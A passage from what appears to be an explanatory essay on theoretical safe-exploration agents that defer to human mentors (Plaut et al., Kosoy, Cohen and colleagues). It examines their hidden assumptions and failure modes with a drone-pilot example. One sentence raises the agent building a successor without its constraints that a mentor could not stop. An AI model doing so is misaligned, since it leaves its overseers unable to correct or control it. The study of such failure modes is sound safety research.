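Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the L required for this protection, and the bound on lost performance grows with L². With L = 999, one term of that bound is so large that the bound is uninformative until the agent has taken about 2 × 10²⁰ steps.

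The agent also lets its mentors explore at random, for a share of the time that slowly approaches zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem's schedule has a mentor in control about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion.

The agent is a mathematical idealisation that no computer can run exactly. It can't distinguish good surprises from bad ones, so it may never do harmless things that its mentors have never done. It might also build a successor without the same constraints, and a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop that successor.

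### Does the agent start with "no prior knowledge"?

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues write that their agent begins with "no prior knowledge". It is true that nobody tells it the dynamics, the rewards or a safe policy. But the guarantee depends on several facts that the agent cannot check safely by itself:

- A mentor is always available, answers before the agent has to act, and follows one fixed policy that depends only on the state the agent sees.
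- The agent knows a class of limited complexity that contains this policy.
- The agent can measure how far apart states are, and the mentor's advice carries over between states that are close together.
- Either the states are spread out enough, or the policy class has a finite Littlestone dimension.

All of these are prior assumptions. The impossibility theorems show that the agent needs both the limited policy class and the similarity, and the junction shows that it needs the mentor.

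Plaut and colleagues defend the similarity assumption with an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the two cases would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need the description, only the distance to the nearest relevant case. The method spares the designer from writing down the dangers, but whoever provides the distance still has to judge which situations are alike, which requires knowing about the jump or having data that reveal it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly remains a major open problem.

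Suppose the pilot can see ice on the drone's wings, but the drone measures only wind speed. On a clear day at a wind speed of 0.3, the pilot chooses the mountain route. On an icy day at the same wind speed, the pilot would choose the valley, because the mountain route would carry a 50% risk of a crash. The distance between the drone's inputs on these two days is zero, so local generalization fails for every L. The drone sees a familiar wind speed, doesn't ask the pilot, and may take the mountain route.

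### A mentor who is wrong or does not see the danger

Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, so their guarantee still holds when the mentor is bad, but it is worthless. Suppose the pilot wrongly chooses the mountain route at wind speeds between 0.70 and 0.72, where it carries a 1% risk of a crash. In a million trips with uniformly random wind speeds, about 20,000 fall in that band. The pilot and the drone are both almost certain to crash at least once, so the drone's regret is close to zero. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if there isn't one.

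Kosoy's agent can often repeat a mistake that its mentor makes only rarely, because it checks whether the mentor might take an action but not how often. Suppose the mentor has a one-in-a-billion chance of taking a fatal action under every remaining hypothesis. The agent then allows that action, and may choose it whenever it looks best under the hypothesis the agent has drawn. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the mentor never take such an action, which a human mentor can hardly guarantee.

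A mentor who doesn't recognise a danger may still protect the agent from it. Suppose the pilot always flies high through a mountain pass out of habit, unaware that a cable hangs below. The pilot might let the drone fly low if it asked for permission, but would fly high if it asked for a demonstration. Cohen and colleagues give this as a reason for using demonstrations, since mentors may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar. They think letting the mentor block actions is better when the mentor can recognise the risky ones, because it interferes less with an otherwise successful agent.

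The methods would handle the cable differently. Plaut and colleagues' agent flies low only if the pilot has done so in a similar situation. Kosoy's agent flies low only if the pilot might do so under every remaining hypothesis. Mentee could hit the cable after calculating that flying low saves time. The Golden Handcuffs agent would hand over control before its first low flight if L were large enough.

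A mentor may also be safe only in ordinary situations. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of earlier actions by other policies. A pilot who has never let a drone enter a steep dive may not know how to recover if the agent hands over control during one. On Mars, the communication delay might also make the mentor's answer arrive too late for a drone in a dive, though a rover that can safely stand still could wait for it.

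Finally, the agent's own actions might make the mentor unreliable. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an essay from the same line of work as Kosoy's paper, allows for "corrupt states" in which the mentor's behaviour is no longer informative. It proves that the agent still obtains most of the achievable value, but only under strong assumptions about the mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* later relaxed the requirement that the mentor be most likely to choose the best action, but still required the mentor to avoid every catastrophic action.
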